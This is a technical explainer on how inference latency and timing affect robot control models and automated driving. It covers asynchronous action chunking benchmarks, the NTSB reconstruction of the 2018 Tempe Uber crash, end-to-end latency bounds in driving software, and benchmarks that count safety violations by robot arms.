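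Average staleness does not explain everything, though. With a target that hardly moved and a latency of 250 milliseconds, both asynchronous modes cut π0.5's success at release from 93% to 76%, while synchronous execution reached 91%. Old images can't explain that drop, because the scene barely changed. After the first chunk, however, the asynchronous arm executed the sixth to tenth actions of each chunk, while the synchronous arm executed the first five, and the model's later predictions may be worse. Keeping the arm moving did not always help with very fast targets either. When the bowl moved at 0.2 metres a second and latency was 200 milliseconds, the synchronous arm grasped it and finished the task in 32% of attempts, compared with 24% for the lazy mode and 27.5% for the continuous one.

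### Differences between models

MolmoAct2 gained about as much as π0.5 from removing the pauses. At the same speed and latency, its success at release rose from 57% to 92%. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30% to 32%.

These results do not show that GR00T tolerates pauses. It succeeds about 97% of the time in the original LIBERO layouts, but even with almost no motion and no latency, placing the target elsewhere along the new path cut its success at release to 52%. For this model, the benchmark measures sensitivity to unfamiliar positions at least as much as sensitivity to delay. MolmoAct2 succeeded at set-down in 74% of attempts with a nearly stationary plate and in 100% when the plate moved at 0.025 metres a second. The moving plate helped because MolmoAct2 tended to leave the bowl on the rim and stop, and the plate then dragged the bowl onto itself.

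### Predicting success at other latencies

Testing every combination of speed, latency and schedule takes thousands of attempts. Wen and colleagues therefore looked for a formula that could fill the gaps, and they treat latency as if it made the target faster. If S₀(v) is the success rate at target speed v with no latency, then success under another configuration X is roughly S₀(λv), where:

λ = 1 + a × (s − s₀)/s₀ + b × I/H

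Here s is the staleness under X, s₀ is the staleness of synchronous execution with no latency, and I is the number of idle steps per chunk. The coefficients a and b measure how sensitive a given model on a given task is to old images and to pauses.

For π0.5 at set-down, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. In the example above, s₀ is 2 steps. Synchronous execution doubles this to 4 steps and adds two idle steps for every five actions, so λ = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 × 0.4 = 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 metres a second is about as hard to hit as one moving at 0.146 metres a second without latency. Under continuous execution, λ is 1.08. For drawer-opening, a is close to zero and b is 1.41, which is why removing the pauses restored nearly all the lost success.

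Wen and colleagues fitted the coefficients to results at 0, 100 and 200 milliseconds, then used them to predict success at 50, 150 and 250. The root-mean-square error was 5.7 percentage points for π0.5 and 7.8 for MolmoAct2. Random variation in samples of 200 attempts would produce an error of about 4 points even if the formula were exact, so the result for π0.5 is good. The errors grew with latency, from 4.2 points at 50 milliseconds to 7.0 at 250. The formula fails for GR00T, where the fitted value of a for set-down is −1.00, which would mean that older images help.

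The formula can be used to choose a schedule for a given computer and network. Wen and colleagues did this for π0.5 at set-down, with a plate moving at 0.075 metres a second, on four combinations of hardware and connection. The formula correctly predicted the best measured schedule in all four cases. The best schedule for a nearby graphics card, with a latency of 38 milliseconds, succeeded in 95% of simulated attempts, while the best for a slow cloud connection, with a latency of 218 milliseconds, succeeded in 41.5%.

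### Checks in another simulator and on a real arm

These models were not trained on moving targets, but delay also harmed one that was. Wen and colleagues used a different simulator to test the model from *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on 200,000 simulated attempts at handling mostly moving objects. A synchronous latency of 240 milliseconds reduced how fast the target could move with the model still succeeding half the time, from 0.21 to 0.13 metres a second for release and from 0.080 to 0.047 for grasping. Pauses did most of the harm to this model's grasping, whereas old images had done most of the harm to π0.5's, so the task alone does not determine which remedy will work.

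In the real-robot test, MolmoAct2 controlled a small SO-101 arm, and a motor pulled the target along a straight 30-centimetre path. When the target was stationary, the arm succeeded in every attempt at every latency. When the target was a small bag moving at 0.02 metres a second, raising the latency from 267 to 467 milliseconds cut successful grasps from three in five to none. When the arm had to drop the bag into a bowl moving at 0.05 metres a second, it succeeded in two of five attempts with synchronous execution, four with lazy execution and all five with continuous execution.

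These results all point the same way as the simulations, but each setting was tried only five times. If the change had no effect, a gap of three against none, or five against two, would still arise by chance about one time in six. The simulations remain the main evidence for the size of the effect, and the robot test shows only that nothing obvious contradicts them.

### When the arm runs out of actions

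Xie and colleagues ran their own test of the model with added delay. The model outputs chunks of 20 actions at 25 steps a second, takes about six steps to compute each chunk, and uses continuous execution. With two or four extra steps of delay, its success rate over a wide range of tasks stayed at 47.06%. With six extra steps it fell to 44.44%, and with eight to 41.94%.

The threshold follows from the chunk's length of 20 actions. If the model takes m steps to produce a chunk, the arm skips the chunk's first m actions and has 20 − m left. These must last the m steps until the next chunk arrives, so m can be at most 10. Six steps plus four exactly reaches this limit. At 12 steps, the arm has eight actions for a 12-step wait, so it stands idle for four steps.

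This agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that pauses hurt this model more than old images do, at least when grasping. Oddly, though, success and average completion time were identical to two decimal places with zero, two and four extra steps of delay. Extra delay changes which actions the arm executes, so chance alone should have produced some difference. The drop beyond the threshold is easier to believe than the identical results below it.

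When the same model computed continuously but did not skip late actions, its success rate fell to 39.72%, because it executed movements meant for where the object had been.

### Too many actions from one image

A longer execution horizon also means the arm acts on older images, even if the model is fast. Nguyen and colleagues varied the horizon for SmolVLA, a small VLA, on LIBERO tasks with stationary objects. The model always predicted 50 actions, and the arm executed between 1 and 50 of them before the model received a new image. They ran 50 attempts at each setting.

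| Actions executed per inference | Success | Actions per second of inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 94% | 11.2 |
| 16 | 98% | 35.8 |
| 32 | 80% | 70.1 |
| 50 | 38% | 109.4 |

The arm succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts when it executed 16 actions per inference, but in only 19 when it executed all 50 actions. Nothing in the scene moved by itself, so the failures probably came from the arm's own errors, which grew while it followed an old plan. Chunk length affects recovery for the same reason. Running inference after every action was not best either, although some of the variation below 32 actions per inference may be chance.

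The last column gives throughput, the number of executed actions divided by the inference time. Throughput triples as the number of executed actions rises from 16 to 50, but success falls sharply. A throughput figure for a robot model therefore means little without the execution horizon.

### Joining one chunk to the next

Asynchronous execution can make the arm jerk violently when it switches from one chunk of actions to the next. For example, the old chunk may be steering the arm over an obstacle when the new one plans to go under it. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) addresses this with a method called real-time chunking. The method locks the actions that the arm will execute while the model computes, then makes the model generate the rest of the new chunk as a continuation of them, much as image software fills in a missing part of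 a picture. The old chunk has less influence on actions further ahead, so new camera images can still change those.

Tests of real-time chunking used π0.5 on a two-armed robot, in 480 attempts at six tasks such as folding shirts and plugging in network cables. With 100 or 200 milliseconds of added latency, real-time chunking completed as much work per unit of time as before, while synchronous execution slowed steadily. Averaging the old and new chunks failed at these delays because the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. A simulator without such a stop could record this failure as merely poor performance.

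Most of the objects in these tasks stayed still, so the tests measure smooth motion and lost time more than aim. In Xie and colleagues' simulations with moving objects, real-time chunking succeeded in 39.83% of attempts, almost the same rate as switching abruptly between chunks. A smooth movement still misses if it is aimed at the wrong place. The comparison is not clean, however, because real-time chunking used a separately trained model in these simulations.

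Other methods aim to correct for the delay itself. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) lists several, including training with simulated delays and giving the model an estimate of where the robot will be when it acts. That estimate does not show where the target will be, so the model also needs some information about motion. Giving Xie and colleagues' model a second image, taken 80 milliseconds before the current one, raised its success rate from 38% to 47% and barely increased its computing time. As in streaming perception, forecasting made up for part of the delay.

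### What a constant latency leaves out

VLALagBench gives every run of the model the same latency. Xie and colleagues also added fixed delays, as did Nguyen and colleagues. Real latency varies from one run to the next, which engineers call jitter, and is occasionally very long.

Suppose a model takes 50 milliseconds in 95% of runs and 1,050 milliseconds in the other 5%. Its average latency is 100 milliseconds, the same as in the main VLALagBench comparison. In 1,050 milliseconds, a plate moving at 0.1 metres a second travels 10.5 centimetres, more than three times the error that set-down allows. This model could still do better overall than one with a constant 100-millisecond delay, since most of its runs are faster. The outcome depends on whether a long delay falls during the final approach, which a test at a constant 100 milliseconds can't measure.

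Jitter can also make an asynchronous arm run out of actions before its next chunk is ready. Xie and colleagues' arm never has to wait if latency is always 10 steps. If latency is randomly either 6 or 14 steps, the average is still 10, but two slow runs in a row leave the arm without actions for eight steps, or about a third of a second. Real-time chunking plans for the longest delay among its recent runs, which helps with ordinary jitter but not with a delay longer than any of those. Locking more actions as a precaution would make the arm slower to react the rest of the time.

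Li and colleagues found that scores in their streaming tests varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 0.5%. But success rates and average scores are poorly suited to detecting rare delays. Suppose one inference in 10,000 takes a full second. The arm in the synchronous example, which starts an inference about every 350 milliseconds, would meet such a delay roughly once an hour. With synchronous execution, a VLALagBench attempt involves at most 120 inferences, so the delay would affect no more than 1.2% of attempts. Even if all of those attempts failed, the change in success rate would be smaller than the sampling error of 200 attempts. Evaluators would need to log every response time over many hours of operation to find such delays, and they would need a worst-case bound to rule them out.

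## Timing from sensor to brake in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but it never braked hard.

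### From detection to impact

Uber's software classified each object, for example as a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path from its tracked movement and the usual behaviour of its class. When the class changed, the software ignored the earlier tracking. It treated unknown objects as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
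| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | One-second wait begins |
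| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert and plan for gradual slowing |

The software changed its classification of the pedestrian several times as she walked across the road, and after most changes it treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted a little longer, it predicted that she would move with the traffic in the adjacent lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

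Slow computing does not explain the 4.4 seconds between detection and the recognition of an emergency. Some of the predictions in the table are a tenth of a second apart, so a test of inference latency would probably have found nothing wrong. A test of whether the sensors could detect a pedestrian in time would also have given a good result. The delay appears only if one measures from the event in the world to the car's reaction.

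The system then deliberately waited another second, a delay Uber called action suppression. It did this when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that increased by more than 5 m/s² each second. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. If the danger remained, the system braked only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

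These rules left little chance that the system would brake after the one-second wait. An emergency was defined as a situation that needed more braking than the limits allowed, and a second later the car would be closer and need to brake even harder. The system could brake within its limits only if the situation had eased during the wait, for instance because the pedestrian had moved out of the car's path.

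The design therefore depended on the operator, but the system did not alert her when the wait began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. The alert came with 0.2 seconds left. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also noted that people are very bad at watching for rare failures of automation and get worse as the automation improves.

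### When braking had to begin

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a stops after v²/2a metres. Without braking, it would cover that distance in v/2a seconds, so it must start braking at least that long before impact to stop in time. The test car was travelling at about 19.2 metres a second when the software recognised the emergency. Braking at 7 m/s², it needed 19.2²/14 = 26 metres to stop, so braking had to begin 1.4 seconds before impact. The software recognised the emergency 0.2 seconds too late for that, with about 23 metres left, and the one-second wait used up 19 of them.

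This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full strength at once. Under Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². The car would travel 24.6 metres in that time and still be moving at 14.3 metres a second, so it would need another 14.6 metres to stop.

| Braking | Distance to stop | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once, the most the car could achieve on that road | 20 m | 1.1 s |
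| 7 m/s² at once | 26 m | 1.4 s |
| 7 m/s², building up at 20 m/s³ | 30 m | 1.5 s |
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 39 m | 2.0 s |

Removing the wait alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. If the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within both limits, the car would still have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 miles an hour instead of 39. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 15 miles an hour. With full braking, the car could just have stopped in time, provided the brakes responded within about a tenth of a second.

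A car that brakes too late to stop can still avoid hitting a pedestrian if slowing down delays its arrival enough. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off because its radar and Uber's interfered with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between the two systems' commands. The simulated system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, because she had time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 miles an hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the true benefit might have been smaller.

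The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond. This probably understates the time available. The estimate appears to subtract the 2.1 seconds that a full stop takes, but a car averages only half its initial speed while stopping, so an operator who braked fully 1.1 seconds before the expected impact would still have stopped in time.

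### Adding up the delays in a chain

Even when every prediction is right, information takes time to get from the sensors to the brakes. Driving software is usually a chain of stages, each running at its own rate. In many cars, a stage starts on schedule and uses the latest available result from the stage before it, so a result that arrives just after the start is not used until the next run.

Zhao, Gala and Zeng, in *A Unified Framework for Period and Priority Optimization*, describe a classic upper bound on the total delay, which they take from Davare, Zhu and colleagues (2007):

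L = Σᵢ (Tᵢ + Rᵢ)

Tᵢ is the period of stage i, the time between its scheduled starts. Rᵢ is its worst-case response time, the longest possible time from a scheduled start to the result.

Suppose one stage processes camera images, another tracks objects and predicts their paths, and a third plans the car's movement:

| Stage | Period | Worst-case response time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | 33 ms | 20 ms | 53 ms |
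| Tracking and prediction | 100 ms | 80 ms | 180 ms |
| Planning | 100 ms | 40 ms | 140 ms |
| Whole chain | 233 ms | 140 ms | 373 ms |

In the worst case, a pedestrian steps out just after image processing has started. The next run begins 33 milliseconds later and takes 20 milliseconds. Its result arrives just after tracking has started, so it waits 100 milliseconds for the next tracking run. The tracking result then waits another 100 milliseconds for planning. These waits and the stages' response times add up to 373 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 19.2 metres a second travels about 7 metres, not counting the brakes' own delay. Adding up only the response times would give 140 milliseconds and leave out most of the delay.

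Deliberate waits also count toward the total. A one-second suppression raises it to 1.37 seconds, during which the car travels 26 metres, and braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes another 26 metres. A system with this delay would need to receive evidence of a collision course at least 2.7 seconds before impact. The sensors in Tempe could provide it that early. But the formula holds only if each stage produces a correct result from that evidence the first time it runs, so it can't account for seconds of wrong predictions.

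A stage's response time can be much longer than its computing time because more urgent tasks interrupt it. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, three tasks on one processor need 2, 3 and 10 units of computing time and can run as seldom as every 10, 20 and 40 units. If the most frequent task has the highest priority, the slowest can take 17 units to finish, with 10 for itself, 4 for two runs of the first task and 3 for one run of the second. The second task takes at most 5 units. All three finish well within their own periods, but the bound on the delay through a chain from the second task to the third is 20 + 5 + 40 + 17 = 82 units, which exceeds the example's limit of 63. Checking each stage against its own deadline would miss this. Running the tasks more often shortens the waits but increases the load on the processor, so designers have to choose periods and priorities together.

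The classic bound can be pessimistic, because the stages' schedules may never line up so badly that data just misses every stage. Methods that use the actual schedule give tighter bounds. *Latency upper bound for data chains of real-time periodic tasks* (Kloda, Bertout and Sorel, 2020) derives a bound for a single processor that exceeded the true worst case by less than 10% on average in tests based on a real car's software. Designers can also reduce the delay without making any stage faster, by shifting start times so that results arrive just before the next stage needs them. *Optimal Task Phasing for End-To-End Latency* (Günzel and Becker, 2025) reports that this cut the median worst-case delay by 28% for chains of 50 stages.

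Making one stage faster can make the whole chain slower, because finishing early can change which tasks run next or which data they pick up. A test in which every stage runs as slowly as possible may therefore miss the longest delay. *Scheduling Cause-Effect Chains without Timing Anomalies in End-to-End Latency* (2026) studies these anomalies.

### Proven, measured and extrapolated limits

All these formulas need a reliable worst-case time for each stage. Static analysis can prove one from the program and a model of its hardware, but it works best for simple processors and programs. Makers of graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, publish little about how their chips divide work between programs, so analysts lack an accurate hardware model. A bound that allows for every conceivable interference may be too long to be useful.

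The amount of computation can also vary from image to image. Many networks perform the same calculations on every image, but two-stage networks first search for regions that may contain an object and then examine each region. *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) reports that inference times vary more for two-stage networks. It also describes a test in which three networks ran on separate GPUs and their results were merged. The delay from merging was much larger than the networks' own variations combined, so timing each network alone would not have predicted it.

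A computer can take varying amounts of time to do identical work. *FALCON* (2026) replayed one fixed input 100,000 times on several kinds of hardware for camera-based driving, so the variation in timing came from the computer. The slowest times grew as the runs got longer. Giving one program real-time priority, a common remedy, made its delays worse, while reserving processor cores for it nearly eliminated them.

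*DARIS* (2025), a method for sharing a GPU between several networks, plans for the slowest recent run, as real-time chunking does. Its forecast is the longest of the last five run times. This was mostly accurate in one configuration, but actual times often exceeded it in another.

Extreme-value analysis tries to estimate delays too rare to appear in a test. An analyst chooses a high threshold, collects the run times above it and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. A common choice is the generalized Pareto distribution, under which the chance that a run time above the threshold exceeds it by more than y is:

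(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far run times typically exceed the threshold, and the shape ξ describes how quickly longer run times become rarer. If ξ is negative, the curve has an upper limit on run time, at σ/|ξ| above the threshold; otherwise it has no upper limit.

*Physics-Bounded mmWave Sensing for Schedulable, Privacy-Preserving Human Pose Estimation* (2026) applied this to a radar system that estimates people's poses, using 10,000 frames for each configuration. The fitted shape parameters were between −0.12 and −0.08. A simpler rule, the 99.9th percentile plus 5%, gave a limit 0.4 to 1.3 milliseconds below the estimated time that one frame in a million would exceed.

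That estimate extrapolates to a hundred times the number of frames measured, and it holds only if future conditions resemble those of the test. A new program on the same computer could change the curve. The paper therefore calls its limit a high-confidence probabilistic bound, not a proof. One frame in a million is also not very rare, because at 20 frames a second it comes up about every 14 hours.

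### What recent timing tests found

In *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems*, He and Shi (2025) tested a full-size automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. The vehicle took an average of 522 milliseconds to get from perception to a decision. At the Tempe car's speed, a vehicle travels 10 metres in that time. Passing messages between parts of the software took 369 of the 522 milliseconds, a delay that a faster neural network would do little to reduce. Sharing data directly in memory cut the overall average to 290 milliseconds.

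Those figures are averages, and the maximum can get worse even when the average improves. In a separate test on a small computer, ten programs read the same lidar data (distance measurements made with a laser). The new method cut the average transfer time from 1.6 milliseconds to 0.5, but its slowest transfer took 10 milliseconds, apparently longer than the old method's slowest. He and Shi report that raising the program's priority lowered the maximum, though the same kind of remedy made delays worse in *FALCON*.

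*Fixed-Priority and EDF Schedules for ROS2 Graphs on Uniprocessor* (2025) tested the order in which a processor runs its tasks, using a simulated version of Autoware. With the standard scheduler, data always travelled from the lidar to the collision estimate within the 100-millisecond deadline. With a better order, the worst observed time fell below 25 milliseconds. The test covered only part of the chain from sensor to brake, so its results are not comparable with the 522 milliseconds measured on the vehicle.

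Test conditions matter as much as test length, because a test on a quiet computer can miss delays that appear when other programs are running. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) timed 50,000 runs of each of several image-recognition networks. On a quiet computer, the slowest runs were similar whether the main processor or the GPU started them. With other programs competing for the computer, runs started by the main processor had occasional long delays, which recurred when the test was repeated. When the GPU started its own runs, the gap between the fastest and slowest stayed between 9 and 86 microseconds.

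Ordinary processor settings can also lengthen the delay. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes Autoware tests in which end-to-end latency rose with variable processor speeds and with hyperthreading, which lets one core run two tasks at once. Evaluators therefore need to report the hardware, its settings, the competing load and the number of runs with each timing result.

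Nobody has yet combined such improvements into a guarantee for a complete driving system. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reviews work on individual layers, from scheduling to data transfer, and concludes that no combination of them can fully guarantee the whole system's safety. For now, developers can prove time limits for some stages but have to measure others, so any limit on the total time also relies on measurement.

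### False braking and late braking

Uber told investigators that it used the one-second wait because it was worried about false alarms, which would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. Sudden braking can cause a crash from behind. Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say whether false braking played a part in any of these. It accepted that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system under development, but criticised combining this with not braking when it could make a collision less severe but not prevent it.

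Overall accuracy doesn't help evaluators judge this trade-off because emergencies are rare. If a car needs to brake hard for two seconds in 100 hours of driving, a system that never brakes hard is right 99.999% of the time. Evaluators should instead report the number of false braking events per mile of ordinary driving and the share of hazards requiring braking for which the system brakes late or not at all. Both rates should come from the same software and settings. Most of the hazards will have to be staged or simulated. Braking counts as late if it begins after the deadline for avoiding the collision.

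Suppose tests of one car with three different waiting times gave these invented results:

| Wait before hard braking | False braking per 10,000 km | Late or missing braking per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 |
| 0.3 s | 3 | 25 |
| 1 s | 1 | 240 |

Lengthening the wait from 0.3 seconds to one second makes late reactions almost ten times as common, but the two columns have different denominators, so that increase can't be compared directly with the drop in false braking. If a real emergency occurs once every 100,000 kilometres, a million kilometres contain ten. Over that distance, the longer wait causes about two more late reactions and prevents 200 cases of false braking. It would be the better choice if more than about one in 90 of those cases led to harm as serious as that from a late reaction. That depends on the traffic behind the car, so the report should also give the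 consequences of both kinds of error.

For late braking, the most useful consequence to report is the speed at impact. A car that hits someone at 15 miles an hour has about 15% of the energy it would have at 39, but each crash counts as one collision. The number of staged hazards also matters, because even 300 without a late reaction would leave a true rate of up to 1% possible, by the calculation for tests without failures.

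During the wait, a system can also alert the operator immediately and brake gently while it checks the hazard, which does less harm than full braking if the alarm is false. Braking at 3 m/s² for one second reduces the car's speed by 3 m/s. Better predictions can reduce both false alarms and late braking, because they give the software longer to confirm a hazard before it must brake.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracked movement when its class changed and to allow for people crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car started braking more than four seconds before impact. Uber also removed the wait, raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 m/s³, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision. It reported no increase in false hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than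 25 miles an hour, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² stops in 9 metres and can start braking as late as 0.8 seconds before impact, so it has less need to brake on uncertain evidence. Uber's result therefore doesn't show how often the same software would have braked falsely at the 45 miles an hour it had allowed in Tempe.

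## Robot benchmarks that count safety violations

The NTSB investigated a single crash in Tempe, but researchers can make a simulated robot attempt the same task hundreds of times and count how often it breaks a safety limit, without endangering anyone. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to robot arms by adding hazards to LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Wen and colleagues adapted to test latency.

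### Hazards and how the benchmark detects violations

The benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups. In the first, the robot arm must grasp an object by a suitable part. In the second, it works alongside a simulated person. In the third, there are still or moving obstacles on the table. In the fourth, a simulated hand, holding an object, is in the arm's way. In the fifth, a model is given a picture and an instruction and must refuse if the instruction is dangerous.

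The simulator's physics engine tracks which objects are touching. If the robot touches anything marked off limits for the task, however lightly, the benchmark records a violation. For delicate things such as a hand, it can also measure how hard each side of the gripper presses and record a violation above a set force. Any violation ends the attempt and counts as a failure, so the benchmark's success rate includes only attempts completed without a violation.

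Cui and colleagues tested eight VLAs on the first four groups, after training them on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. The demonstrations excluded the hardest level of each group, which has unfamiliar obstacles, hand poses, object angles or wordings. π0.5 did best overall, with success rates from 35.3% to 88.7%. OpenVLA-OFT's grasping success rate fell from 79.3% to 1.3% when the objects lay at unfamiliar angles.

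The fifth group is an open-loop test, because the model only accepts or refuses instructions and nothing moves. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly harmful instructions but only 20% of those with a subtle trap. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so Cui and colleagues also ran a version with harmless instructions mixed in.

### Success beside collisions

| Controller | Training on the benchmark | Safe success | Collision | Other failure |
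|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 0.7% | 75.7% | 23.6% |
| π0.5 | Demonstrations without obstacles | 18.7% | 60.3% | 21.0% |
| π0.5 | 50 safe demonstrations per task | 48.9% | 12.7% | 38.4% |
| π0.5 | 500 safe demonstrations per task | 51.3% | 10.0% | 38.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 500 safe demonstrations per task | 42.7% | 11.7% | 45.6% |
| CuRobo, a planner given exact positions | Not needed | 87.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

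The last four rows come from tests with unfamiliar hands and held objects. The first two rows may cover a different mix of tasks, so only large differences between them and the rest are informative. Training on safe demonstrations cut π0.5's collision rate by almost 50 percentage points but raised its success rate by only about 30. In the other attempts, which ended with neither a success nor a collision, the arm often hesitated or swung back and forth until time ran out, or it picked up the wrong object.

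The success rate can also stay nearly level while safety gets worse. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate fell from 58.0% to 56.3% and its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%. If each rate comes from 150 attempts, as the design of the main test implies, the increase amounts to five or six extra collisions, which could be chance.

An attempt ends at the first violation, so the benchmark can't measure whether the arm would have finished the task, or how long and how hard it would have kept pressing.

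### What expected cost hides

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, let the robot continue and add up a cost. Their robot finds and fetches objects in simulated houses. Each step in which it breaks a rule, such as the one against touching a hot stove, costs 1. An event that unfolds over several steps, such as knocking a knife off the edge of a table, costs 1 in total. They train the robot by trial and error to solve a constrained decision problem:

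maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the total reward in an episode (one attempt at a task), C is the total cost, d is the limit, and E is the average over many episodes. The full version gives later steps less weight and can have several costs, each with its own limit.

On the fetching task, Zhang and colleagues' method succeeded 63.7% of the time at an average cost of 8.1, compared with 60.5% and 43.4 for an earlier method called FLaRe. They report an 83.58% cut in cost across three tasks, which matches the fall in the summed costs from 62.8 to 10.3. Fetching accounts for two-thirds of that reduction. An average cost of 8.1 is still far from zero, and, like the budget of 0.1 collisions per run in the earlier example, it doesn't show how the violations are spread across episodes.

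Suppose one control policy makes a single mild contact in each of 100 episodes, and another makes 100 contacts in one episode and none in the other 99. Both have an average cost of 1, so both satisfy a limit of 1:

| Measure | One contact in every episode | 100 contacts in one episode |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Violation rate per episode | 100% | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |

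The violation rate is the share of episodes with at least one violation. The last row is a tail average, also called conditional value at risk, which measures how bad the worst episodes are. Estimating it reliably takes a lot of data. If the second policy has one bad episode in 100 on average, a new test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none, and the tail average would then be zero.

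### Duration, severity and margin

A cost of 1 per step also doesn't distinguish the number of violations from their duration. Leaning on a cupboard for 20 steps adds the same total cost as touching it 20 separate times, and a hard blow adds no more than a light touch.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the duration and severity of safety violations separately. They recorded ordinary LIBERO tasks and simulated kitchen tasks called RoboCasa-365, then checked the recordings against up to eight kinds of limit. These include 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for an object the robot should leave alone, and 15 degrees of tilt for an object that might spill.

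Violations of the force limit typically lasted 50 milliseconds in LIBERO and 200 milliseconds in the kitchens, while an object that the robot had pushed out of place typically stayed there for over two seconds. Duration is therefore a useful measure for displaced objects but much less useful for impacts, where peak force matters more.

To compare severity across different units, Fan and colleagues set a second, severe level for each limit. Severity rises linearly from 0 at the limit to 1 at the severe level and stays at 1 beyond it. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, contacts of 201, 300 and 500 newtons score 0.005, 0.5 and 1. An episode's score is the severity of its worst violation. Averaging over all episodes, including safe ones, mixes severity with frequency again. In the kitchens, π0 averaged 0.318 and π0.5 averaged 0.195. Dividing by the share of episodes with a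 violation gives 0.57 and 0.40, so π0's violations were also more severe on average when they happened.

The signed margin measures how close a robot came to a limit, even if it never crossed it. Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.20 metres from a person, and four readings put it at 0.42, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.27 metres. Subtracting the limit from each reading gives margins of 0.22, 0.11, −0.02 and 0.07 metres. The worst margin is −0.02 metres, so the robot crossed the limit by two centimetres. Reporting only the average margin, 0.095 metres, would hide this violation.

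The worst margin is particularly useful when a test contains no violations, because the count alone gives only an upper bound on their rate. A policy that never comes within ten centimetres of the limit is probably safer than one that repeatedly comes within one centimetre. But the worst reading can miss the closest approach. A robot moving at half a metre a second, with readings 50 milliseconds apart, could come more than a centimetre closer and move away again between two readings.

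Cui and colleagues used a margin of this kind to control a real arm. Their program adjusted π0's planned movements to preserve the margin, and the arm went around a bottle it had previously knocked over. They show only this scenario, and their benchmark results count collisions without reporting margins.

### Counting success and safety together

Counting safety violations can change which control policy ranks higher. If one policy succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts but breaks a limit in 18 of those successes, it has 72 safe successes. A policy that succeeds in only 80 of 100 attempts but breaks a limit in two of those successes has 78.

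Separate totals for successes and violations are not enough to work out how many successes were safe. If a report gives only 90 successes in 100 attempts and 18 episodes with violations, up to ten of those episodes could have been failures, so the number of safe successes could be anything from 72 to 82. Multiplying the success rate by the safety rate doesn't give the right figure either, because success and safety are related. In Fan and colleagues' tests, 58% of failures involved a violation, compared with 22% of successes. For OpenVLA on LIBERO, multiplying gives 54% safe successes, but the true figure was 59%.

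The four possible outcomes have to be counted directly. For two of the control policies in the kitchen tests, with 900 attempts each, they were:

| Outcome | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 44.2% | 23.1% |
| Unsafe success | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Safe failure | 5.9% | 28.9% |
| Unsafe failure | 12.2% | 28.0% |

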